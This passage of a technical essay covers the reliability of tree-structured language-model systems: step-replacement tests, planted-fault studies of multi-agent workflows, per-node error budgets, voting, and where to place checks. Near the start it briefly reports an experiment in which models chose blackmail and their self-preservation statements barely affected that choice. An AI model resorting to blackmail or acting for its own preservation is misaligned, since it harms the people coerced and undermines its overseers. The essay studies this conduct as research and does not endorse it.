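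importance⁺⁺(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every later position j) ‖ p(A) ].

The ordinary measure gave all types of sentence roughly the same importance, but the stricter one showed that plans mattered more than other sentences and that statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

A tester measuring a node's importance should leave the other branches of the tree free to supply the same information, but measuring a fact's importance requires removing it everywhere. For example, deleting the repair record from c1 doesn't change the verdict if c2 has also found it, but the verdict is wrong if neither has.

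Models may also ignore a replacement that does not fit the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubts, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. An artificial error can therefore make a node look safer than it is. It is better to use wrong answers that the model actually gives to the subquestion, although at an error rate of 5% it takes 20 attempts on average to obtain one.

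### Which written reasoning steps matter

Most replacement experiments concern the reasoning a single model writes before it answers. Their estimates of the share of steps that matter vary widely, partly because they replace steps in different ways.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one right and one wrong solution to each, with 144 sentences on average, and resampled 100 times at each sentence. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer most, and calculations influenced it less. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and made it answer at once, calculations changed the answer most. Both results make sense if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. In that case, the final answer needs the calculation,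 but the model would still do it when resampled.

Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each step of solutions by small Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On their main test set, 1.8% of the smallest model's steps qualified. In one of them, the model suspected a mistake in a point's coordinates, which raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. A similar-sounding step earlier in the same solution had no effect.

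Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, corrupted correct steps instead. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. The researchers replaced one result and checked whether the final answer changed to match the replacement. Qwen3-4B's answer changed to match in 88.2% of cases when they edited the text. It did so in 76.9% when they left the text alone and changed the model's internal activations at that step, compared with 11.3% when they made the same change at a random position. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate in the activation test fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six, so many of its written steps contributed little to its answers on longer chains.

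Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted steps from correct solutions. They first cut each solution at the point where it already supported the right answer, then removed steps while the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and the remaining text stayed plausible. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained. In a smaller test on ten questions, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, replaced steps with incompatible ones and also found that many steps were unnecessary.

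| Source | Change to a step | Steps that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Corrupt the text | 88.2% |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Corrupt the internal activations | 76.9% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Delete as many steps as possible | 18% to 31% |
| Du and colleagues | Resample | 1.8% |

The tasks explain part of the spread, since every step in a chain of lookups is essential, while long mathematical solutions contain repetition. The way a step is changed also matters. A wrong step may mislead a model even if the model could do without that step. A step that the model always gets right shows no influence under resampling, even if much depends on it. The 1.8% therefore does not estimate the share of essential nodes in a tree.

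Replacing steps is a more reliable way to measure their influence than reading them. When Du and colleagues asked untrained models to pick out consequential steps, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. In experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, a judge model was at most 60% accurate at telling necessary steps from removable ones, and deleting steps in random order left shorter solutions than following the judge's ranking. These results also cast doubt on the labels that Mo and colleagues gave to critical search steps.

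### From steps in a chain to nodes in a tree

Replacing a subanswer takes much less computation in a tree than in a chain if the tree's subquestions do not change during the run, because only the nodes above the replaced one have to run again. Replacing each node except the root once takes 6,372 recombination steps in the tree with 1,365 nodes and five levels below the root, compared with 930,930 in a chain of 1,365 steps. The advantage shrinks if an agent chooses later subquestions based on earlier subanswers, since a replacement can then change other branches too.

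Editing text is also a more suitable test for a tree than for a single model's reasoning, where an edit doesn't settle whether the model computed its answer from the written step or by some internal route. An isolated parent node receives only its children's text, not their internal activations, so changing a child's text changes everything that child contributes.

The percentages do not carry over from chains to trees. A model that continues its own reasoning can often use the original question and all its earlier work to reconstruct a missing or damaged step. A parent that receives only short answers has less information for this, so an error that is harmless in a chain may be fatal in a tree. But a tree can also contain deliberate redundancy, such as the extra strength measurements, that an ordinary chain lacks.

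Plans were influential in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, which suggests testing how a tree splits its question as well as how it answers the parts. The tester would have the parent choose its subquestions again and rerun everything below it, which takes far more computation than replacing one subanswer.

Large trees also produce false alarms. If a tester checks 1,000 harmless nodes at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to matter. Du and colleagues reduce these false alarms by looking for lasting jumps in the success rate along a chain, which lets them pool the reruns from neighbouring steps. Sibling nodes in a tree have no such order, so the tester needs more reruns per node or a second round of tests on the nodes that appeared to matter.

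## Natural and planted errors in working decomposition systems

Replacement tests can also show where a working system is most sensitive to error. Several teams have planted errors at many points in such systems, and others have traced errors that occurred naturally. One early experiment used people instead of language models.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

In 2020, Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes to undermine each step.

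Each judge saw only one step of the review. At the top of the tree, judges estimated how likely the root claim was, assuming the subclaims were all true. Lower down, they estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes. At least four people judged each step, and the root claim counted as true only if every step passed. Wrongly rejecting one step is therefore fatal to a true claim, and catching one bad step is enough to reject a false one.

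The full trees had 4.2 steps on average. Judges who saw only the root claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. The table shows the results for three versions of the trees, and its first two rows include two extra trees.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
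| Root claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Root claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. With another pass mark, the accuracy of the full trees was 55%. The last two rows differ by only about two trees, so the experiment does not show that the extra level of subclaims helped.

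With the pass mark in the last row, one very sceptical judge was usually enough to reject a step. The system rejected nearly all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. If wrong rejections were independent, accepting 42% of true claims over 4.2 steps would mean each sound step passed about 81% of the time.

To find out where errors arose, Ought used a more lenient pass mark, which led to 9 false claims being accepted and 12 true ones being rejected. In 8 of the 9 wrong acceptances, judges had overlooked missing key evidence. One such claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because rebuttals had to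 be quotes, and a quote cannot show what a review leaves out.

In 8 of the 12 wrong rejections, the expert who built the tree made a mistake, such as choosing an ambiguous claim or an overly specific subclaim. In 6, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a review may describe what makes a film innovative over two paragraphs without ever calling it that, and a few short quotes cannot convey the effect. These errors came from how the experts split the argument and how little text each judge could see, so better judges would not have fixed them.

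### Planted faults in 100 workflows

In *Sherlock* (2025), Ro, Qiu and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin looked for the most vulnerable nodes in more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks. A language model had designed each workflow as a graph of model calls, in which one call's output can feed several others. The researchers planted three kinds of fault.

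| Fault | What the researchers changed | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | The node's instructions | 28.6% |
| Lost context | Some or all of what earlier nodes had passed on | 18.7% |
| Faulty execution | The node's output | 52.7% |

The shares come from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail in practice. Ro and colleagues planted a fault at one node at a time and reran the later steps. They defined a node's vulnerability as the average loss in the final result over all the faults planted there. The experiment took more than 15,000 runs.

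Final nodes were the most vulnerable, then first nodes, then middle nodes. Ro and colleagues explain that later nodes can often correct an error in the middle, but no node comes after the final one to correct its errors. An error in the first node may be a misreading of the task, which then affects everything else.

Nodes with more inputs were also more vulnerable. Final nodes often combine several branches, so this may partly be the effect of position again. The number of outputs made little or no difference. An error with more outputs reaches more nodes, but the harm depends on whether it reaches every route to the right answer. In the bridge tree, a wrong registration number is fatal because it misdirects both archive searches. If the tree had a third search that did not use the number, the same error with the same two outputs could be harmless.

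The team used these findings to make a rule for placing checks. The first check goes to the final node, the second to the first node, and the rest to the middle nodes with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this rule gave higher accuracy than placing checks randomly or at even intervals.

The rule uses only the shape of the graph, so it can miss an essential node. Suppose the bridge workflow has separate steps for splitting the question, combining the measurements, combining the archive searches and drafting the verdict. With four checks, the rule covers those four steps and leaves out the load limit, where an unrepaired error is always fatal.

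The full system also learns which kind of check suits each task. On average, it was 18.3% more accurate than the same workflows without checks, and its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a method that searches for good workflows by trial. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a stronger model, because the nodes ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and one of the available checks used a 70-billion-parameter model for criticism.

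Some checks lowered accuracy. On one set of tool-use tasks, a judge model wrote out the majority answer from several attempts, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.7%. When the same model only had to select one of the attempts, accuracy rose to 71.4%.

### Predicting how far an error spreads

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to use the behaviour of individual agents to predict how an error spreads. Their model, REPA, starts from pairs of runs on the same question, one with a planted error and one without. A separate language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs.

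For a single kind of error, REPA describes each agent with two equations:

x = a₀z + a₁y₁ + … + a_k y_k

y = mx.

Here z is the planted change, if the agent receives it directly, and y₁ to y_k are the changes in the outputs that the agent reads. Together, z and y₁ to y_k combine into x, the change in the agent's input, which the agent turns into y, the change in its own output. Regression on the paired runs gives a and m. REPA tracks four kinds of error, so a and m become matrices, and one kind of error can lead to another.

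One can predict the effect on the final answer by following the error through the graph. Suppose the first agent passes on 0.8 of a planted error, the second passes on 0.5 of the error it receives from the first, and the third passes on 0.9 of the error it receives from the second. The final answer then changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the planted error. If the third agent also reads the first agent's output and passes on 0.3 of that error, this route adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, for a total of 0.60.

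The regression allows no negative values, so it cannot describe errors on different routes cancelling out. A weighted sum also cannot describe how a majority vote masks a single error.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six layouts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. When they ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors affected the final output, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84. It was 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final change directly from the planted one, so information about the agents and their connections helped.

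REPA predicted the size of the effect less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. Across ten sets of questions, its rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. It predicts how much the text changes, not how likely the answer is to become wrong.

REPA can also help find a faulty agent, because it separates the damage an agent does from the damage it inherits. When the researchers disabled one agent, this method identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had changed most.

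In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The loss also depended on the layout. With false information in the shared input, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with rounds of feedback.

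Errors at some agents can be very harmful even when the average loss is only 2 to 4 points. If an error at one agent in ten causes a loss of 30 points and errors at the other nine cause none, the average loss is 3 points.

### Lost and damaged messages

Errors can also arise between nodes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with outdated ones. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration and software repair. The agents worked in one of three layouts:

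- In the *sequential* layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker.
- The *flat* layout adds a direct route that takes a copy of the worker's evidence to the decision-maker.
- In the *hierarchical* layout, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The share of wrong answers was lower, because some tasks also required the right evidence. One run counted as a failure even though its answer was correct, because the message lacked three required pieces of evidence.

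Agents in the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% in the sequential layout and 3.2% in the hierarchical one. The choice of faults explains much of this gap. In the main experiment, five of the six fault types affected the message carrying the worker's evidence, the only message the flat layout duplicates. When that message was lost, the flat layout's advantage was about 66.5 percentage points. When a fault hit an earlier message, the difference was less than 0.7 points, because both routes then depended on the same missing information.

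The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash completed website administration tasks after losing one message. It includes only tasks that the system completed when no message was lost.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for work | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Result from a tool | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Handover of evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Run records show that a lost tool result was often harmless because the agents later received another table of data. In the sequential and hierarchical layouts, this happened in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no further table all failed. After a lost handover, no run used a tool again, so the task could succeed only through the duplicate route. On Reddit, software and office tasks, agents had no later chance to collect the evidence, and losing a request or a tool result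 was fatal in every comparable run.

A second route helps only if the fault does not also reach it. In a smaller test, the researchers added a check that rejected damaged evidence and requested it again. In the sequential layout, this rescued all 18 runs when only the first handover was damaged, but none when the same fault also damaged the replacement. The flat layout succeeded in all 18 runs under both conditions, but failed in all 18 when the fault reached all of its routes.

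Faults also differed in how visible they were. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign. That share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing, and zero for lost handovers and missed deadlines. A second route mainly prevents visible failures, so silent failures made up 51.6% of the remaining failures in the flat layout, compared with 18.6% in the sequential one.

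### Errors that cause other errors

A planted fault is usually the only deliberate error in its run, but natural failures often contain several errors. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) studied 148 runs from TRAIL and 393 from MAST, two collections of agent runs with labelled errors. The MAST runs contained about four kinds of error each.

Hou and colleagues first looked for pairs of error types in which one usually came before the other and made it more likely. After removing pairs that other pairs could explain, they had 13 candidates in TRAIL and 23 in MAST. To test whether the earlier error caused the later one, they had GPT-4o rewrite the faulty step to remove the earlier error, continued the run from there with the original tool results, and had GPT-4o judge whether the later error still appeared.

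The test confirmed 12 of the 13 links in TRAIL and 11 of the 23 in MAST. One confirmed link runs from formatting errors to mistakes in handling context. In TRAIL, the later error disappeared in 57.5% of trials. The MAST runs were recordings that nobody could restart, so a model had to predict how they would have continued. In about 70% of the MAST trials, the judge could not tell whether the later error would have occurred.

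The standard for confirming a link was low. The later error had to disappear in more than 15% of trials, and a single trial was enough. There was also no placebo rerun to show how many later errors would have disappeared by chance, so the 57.5% probably overstates the effect of the repair.

On one part of TRAIL, giving models a list of the links helped most of them identify the kinds of error present. GPT-oss-120B's score rose from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 37.1 to 30.3. In a stricter test, the researchers built the list from 80% of the runs and used it on the rest, and both models they tried improved on both collections. The links were less useful for locating errors, which is what someone repairing a tree needs most.

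If such links are common, the number of errors in a failed run is a poor measure of how many nodes need repair, because correcting one early error may prevent several later ones. But Hou and colleagues measured only whether the later error disappeared, so their results do not show how often a correction would make the final answer correct.

### Do the results agree?

The two studies agree only in part on where errors do the most damage. Ro and colleagues found final nodes most vulnerable, and Zhou and colleagues found that losing the late handover was fatal in two layouts. However, the same loss did little damage in the flat layout, and losing an early message was always fatal on several kinds of task. Both studies fit the simpler explanation that an error does the most damage when no later step can correct it or get the information elsewhere.

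Only Ro and colleagues measured the effect of the number of inputs. Their result concerns errors at the node that combines the inputs and does not mean that extra inputs are harmful in themselves. A second input made the decision-maker in the flat layout safer because it duplicated the first, but in Ought's trees every extra step was another opportunity to reject a true claim.

In both the REPA experiments and the message study, layout made a large difference, and spare agents or routes offered little protection when the same error reached all of them. Neither study establishes a best layout, because Zhou and colleagues' results depend heavily on which message fails, and the two studies used different tasks and arrangements of agents.

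Planted errors may also behave differently from natural ones. Ro and colleagues replaced some outputs with inconsistent ones, which later nodes can detect more easily than a believable mistake. Natural errors in the middle of a workflow may therefore do more damage than these planted ones did. Other planted faults may be too severe, since a lost message removes everything a node contributed, while a natural error may affect only one detail. *EDGE* includes natural errors, but they come from failed runs, so they do not show how often such errors are harmless. Rates of natural repair vary widely with the kind of error.

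The systems were also small. Ought's trees had about four steps, and the layouts in the message study had at most four agents. In a large tree, almost all the nodes are in the middle, and their errors can add up even if each is rarely fatal. Suppose 1,000 middle nodes each independently have a 5% chance of being wrong, and one in a hundred of their errors makes the root answer wrong. Those errors alone would make the root wrong in 39% of runs.

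## The per-node reliability a tree requires

In the previous example, each of the 1,000 middle nodes had a 5% error rate, and their errors made the root wrong in 39% of runs. A tree with ten nodes at the same error rate, all of which had to be right, would fail about as often (40%). The large tree is therefore equivalent to one with about ten essential nodes, and that number determines how reliable each node has to be.

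### The effective number of essential nodes

Let eᵢ be the error rate at node i, and qᵢ the probability that an error there escapes both masking and repair and so makes the root answer wrong. Node i then spoils the root with probability eᵢqᵢ. If such failures are rare, few runs contain two of them, and the probabilities nearly add up:

P(root wrong) ≈ e₁q₁ + e₂q₂ + … + e_N q_N.

If every node has the same error rate e, the sum is e × K, where

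K = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

is the *effective number of essential nodes*. To keep the root's failure rate at or below a tolerated rate δ, the nodes need

e ≤ δ/K.

Suppose the tree with 1,365 nodes must have a root reliability of 90%. If every error is fatal, K is 1,365 and the rule allows an error rate of 0.0073%. The exact all-or-nothing formula gives 0.0077%, or one wrong subanswer in about 13,000. If only 10% of errors escape masking and later steps repair half of those, qᵢ averages 5% and K is about 68. The rule then allows an error rate of 0.15%, twenty times the rate it allows when every error is fatal.

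The table gives the allowed error rate for other values, assuming that errors are independent.

| Share of errors that make the root wrong | K | Allowed for 90% reliability | Allowed for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,365 | 0.0077% | 0.00074% |
| 70% | 956 | 0.011% | 0.0011% |
| 10% | 137 | 0.077% | 0.0074% |
| 5% | 68 | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 14 | 0.77% | 0.074% |

Even a K of 68 requires highly reliable nodes. If each of the 1,365 nodes were wrong 5% of the time, the same rate as the leaves of the bridge tree, the root would be wrong in 97% of runs.

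The 70% row is close to a measured result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, after a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, in a study of 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and bioinformatics tasks. However, annotators marked a step as a mistake only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task, so the share of all wrong steps that are fatal is probably lower. These runs were also chains of steps, without the spare branches a tree can have.

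### When no single error is fatal

The requirement changes if every fatal combination contains at least two errors. With M fatal pairs, each of which occurs with probability e², the root is wrong with probability of about M × e². The error rate may therefore be about

e ≈ √(δ/M).

If the tolerated failure rate falls by a factor of 100, the allowed error rate per node falls by the same factor in a tree with essential nodes. In a tree with fatal pairs it falls only by a factor of 10, because there it is proportional to the square root of the tolerated failure rate.

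The allowed error rate per node still depends on how many pairs of errors are fatal. Suppose 1,364 nodes form 682 pairs, and the root answer is wrong only if both nodes in some pair are wrong. For the root to be 90% reliable, each node may be wrong 1.2% of the time. If instead any two errors in a tree of 1,365 nodes are fatal, there are 930,930 fatal pairs, and the allowed rate drops to about 0.03%. Spare nodes therefore help most when each one backs up a particular other node.

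For the town's bridge, whose cut sets are one single leaf and four pairs, the table shows how often each leaf may be wrong.

| Model of the bridge tree | Verdict 99% reliable | Verdict 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| Real structure | 0.96% | 0.10% |
| Real structure, with three lookups of the load limit and a vote | 3.8% | 1.2% |

In the last row, no single leaf is fatal any more. There are seven fatal pairs: three among the lookups, three among the measurements and one among the archive searches. The extra lookups raise the allowed error rate, but under the all-or-nothing model they appear to lower it, from 0.14% to 0.11%, because the tree now has nine leaves instead of seven.

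These figures assume that the combining steps never fail. The improved tree has four essential combining steps, one for each group of leaves and one for the verdict. If each step is wrong 0.1% of the time, together they use up 0.4 percentage points of the tolerated 1%, and the leaves may be wrong only 2.9% of the time. If each step is wrong 0.25% of the time, they use up the full 1%, and the leaves can never be wrong. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that, in the chemical pipeline, a voting step with a 5% failure rate would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle one of its three models.

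Shared causes of error also tighten the requirement. With a beta factor of 10% in all three groups, the allowable error rate for the leaves falls from 3.8% to 2.3%.

### Reliability amplification

A vote can also lower the error rate at a single node. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2016, under the name *reliability amplification*, for training schemes that repeatedly build a stronger agent out of many weaker ones. If each new agent relies on ten old ones that must all behave well, a failure rate of 1% becomes 9.6% after one round and 63% after two.

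In his proposal, three copies of an agent discuss a question, and each suggests an answer. Each copy then votes for all the suggestions it approves of, and the suggestion with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

If two or three copies fail, the result is assumed to be bad. With independent failures, this has a probability of about 3e². The more common case is that exactly one copy fails, which has a probability of about 3e. Let r be the chance that the bad suggestion then wins against two good ones. The new failure rate is about

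3re + 3e².

Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time. If the good copies cannot recognise good answers, the choice is random, so r is one third and the failure rate stays at about 1%. If r is 10%, the rate drops to 0.3%. It drops to 0.03%, which is of the order of e², only if the good copies always prevail.

Whether voting can keep up with a growing tree depends on K. If each round of building multiplies the failure rate by K and a perfect vote turns e into 3e², the result is 3Ke², which is less than e only if e is below 1/(3K). For K = 10, the cut-off is about 3.3%. Copies that start with a 1% failure rate improve to 0.3% and then 0.03%, but copies that start at 4% get worse, reaching 4.6% and then 5.9%. *Odds Law* (2026) traces results of this kind back to John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If the quality of the parts is above some threshold,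 redundancy and error correction can make the machine as reliable as one likes.

If the good copies prevail only sometimes, there may be no such threshold. With r at 10%, the vote cuts small error rates by a factor of about three, so it can offset a K of at most three. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that one could gain reliability faster than one lost it.

The copies that vote may not fail independently. If a particular question misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. (Christiano's companion proposal, security amplification, is meant for such questions.) The copies may also be unable to agree. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, voting cannot push the failure rate below 1%.

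Tasks with many steps add another difficulty because three copies may have three different sound plans, and choosing one copy's first step commits the group to that copy's plan. If that copy fails later, the others cannot continue unless they have its plan. The copies therefore need a shared plan that any of them could carry out, and discussing it takes time that each could have used to work on its own answer.

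### A million steps in a row

The largest test of voting at every step comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and every move is essential. For a 95% chance of success, the error rate can be no higher than about one in 21 million moves. The models' own error rates were typically around one in a thousand.

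Meyerson and colleagues closed the gap in three ways. First, they made the steps as small as possible. Each call to the model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return only the next move and the new position. Second, they repeated each call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Third, they discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer usually meant the model had become confused. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one answer in ten was wrong.

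If L is the required lead and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^L).

Each vote added to the lead multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by about e/(1 − e). The table gives the resulting chance that every step is right.

| Error rate of one answer | Steps | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
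| 0.1% | 1,048,575 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | Practically 0% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,048,575 | Practically 0% | 34% | 98.9% |

A task with a thousand times as many steps requires a lead of only one more vote. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows like s × ln s. This result depends on keeping the steps small. By the same formulas, at an error rate of 1%, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000, because almost no answer would be entirely correct.

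With a lead of three, GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length, got every move right.

The errors were not completely independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random positions, the model ran twice and got no position wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the team did not discard suspect answers. One position took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer won because it was still the most common.

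*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a more general result that shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose there are n steps with at most A possible wrong answers each, and the right answer is more probable than any wrong one by at least γ. Then

2/γ² × ln(An/δ)

votes per step are enough to keep the total failure rate below δ. With a million steps, ten possible wrong answers and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, this is 153 votes if γ is 50 percentage points, and 3,823 if γ is 10 points. For a thousand steps and a γ of 50 points, it is 98. These are cautious upper limits, but they show that a close contest at each step adds far more to the cost than a long task does. If some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, no number of votes is enough.

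### Steps that more votes cannot fix

Such steps occurred in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, which Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used in *LEAD*. The player swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. As in the million-step experiment, the model received the strategy and made one move per call, and the first answer to lead by three votes was used. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

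| Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Most moves had an error rate near zero, but in the larger puzzles a few exceeded 50%. On those moves, o4-mini typically dropped a checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position. It made the same mistake in most attempts, so voting confirmed it.

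The lookahead in the last column starts when the votes on a move disagree. The model then writes out sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, and the vote uses those sequences. This works better because a position that is hard to get right on its own is sometimes easier to reach from an earlier one, but it used about four times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The hard positions differed between models, so a vote among different models might avoid some of them.

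*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that as the number of samples from one model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The tree with a K of 68 allows an error rate of 0.15%, so voting can make it 90% reliable only if the model's most common answer is right on at least 99.85% of the subquestions.

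Many tasks don't fit this method. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they counted two answers as the same only if the moves matched exactly. The question of how closing a bridge would affect a town's shops has no agreed list of steps, and two sound answers could differ in every sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would be another node that can fail. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that their own guarantee for checked steps may not apply to open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks, or tasks where nobody can say whether a single step is correct.

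In a preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the model itself split multiplication problems into parts, and other calls voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication has exact answers, so the system did not have to compare different good answers.

### Where to spend a checking budget

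Few people can afford dozens of votes at every node. If the budget covers only some checks, the expected benefit of a check at node i is

error rate × influence × chance that the check fixes an error,

and dividing this by the cost shows which check to buy first. The table applies this to the original bridge tree. The last column is the fall in the verdict's failure rate per hour of work, and the costs and success rates of the checks are invented.

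| Leaf | Error rate | Influence | Chance of a fix | Hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (load limit) | 5% | 0.99 | 80% | 4 | 0.99 |
| b1 (measurement) | 5% | 0.090 | 90% | 1 | 0.41 |
| c1 (archive search) | 5% | 0.047 | 50% | 1 | 0.12 |
| d (repair cost) | 5% | 0 | 90% | 1 | 0 |

The load limit is checked first, even though its check takes four times as long. That check leaves the load limit with a 1% error rate. Checking it again would gain at most 0.2 points per hour, so a measurement is checked next. This reduces the influence of the other two measurements by about two fifths, because they are less likely to need each other's support. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, describe the same feedback in safety engineering, where inspectors prioritize the most important components, which makes those components more reliable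 and changes the ranking.

Ro and colleagues likewise based their placement of checks on influence, which they had measured by planting faults.

Some checks also turn right answers into wrong ones. If this happens to a share f of right answers, and the check fixes a share h of wrong ones, the node's error rate falls by

e × h − (1 − e) × f.

If a node has an error rate of 5% and a check fixes 80% of its errors, the check does more harm than good once it spoils more than 4.2% of right answers. This limit falls as the node becomes more reliable. *BudgetVerify* (2026) reports a matching result for questions about financial data, using a system that chooses between no check, a light check and a more expensive one in which the checker first solves the question itself. Across six models, choosing the level case by case gave better accuracy for the same cost than using one level for every answer,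 partly because easy or already correct answers were often better left alone. The first checks brought large gains and later ones brought smaller gains.

The chance of a fix is probably the most overestimated factor. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks. If a check at leaf a fixed 30% of errors instead of 80%, it would gain 0.37 points per hour, less than the measurement would.

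A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this purpose located mistakes better. When it chose the best of several complete runs, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks.

Finding an error is not enough if the next attempt repeats it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 35 of them, returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

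In the model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the checker and one retry draw on the same budget as the original answer. A check is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces failures more than using the same amount of budget to improve the first answer would.

Estimating each node's error rate is another weak point. A common shortcut is to check the answers the model seems least certain about. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) warns that such uncertainty signals can be systematically less reliable for some groups of cases than for others, so ranking all cases together may misdirect the checks.

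Some systems don't account for influence at all. *JOVE* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses which nodes of a task graph to check, but uses the results to learn which model suits which kind of subtask, not to correct the current answer. It aims to maximise the average share of correct nodes. In the bridge tree, a better repair estimate would count as much towards that average as a better load limit, although only the load limit can change the verdict.

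### Errors in K itself

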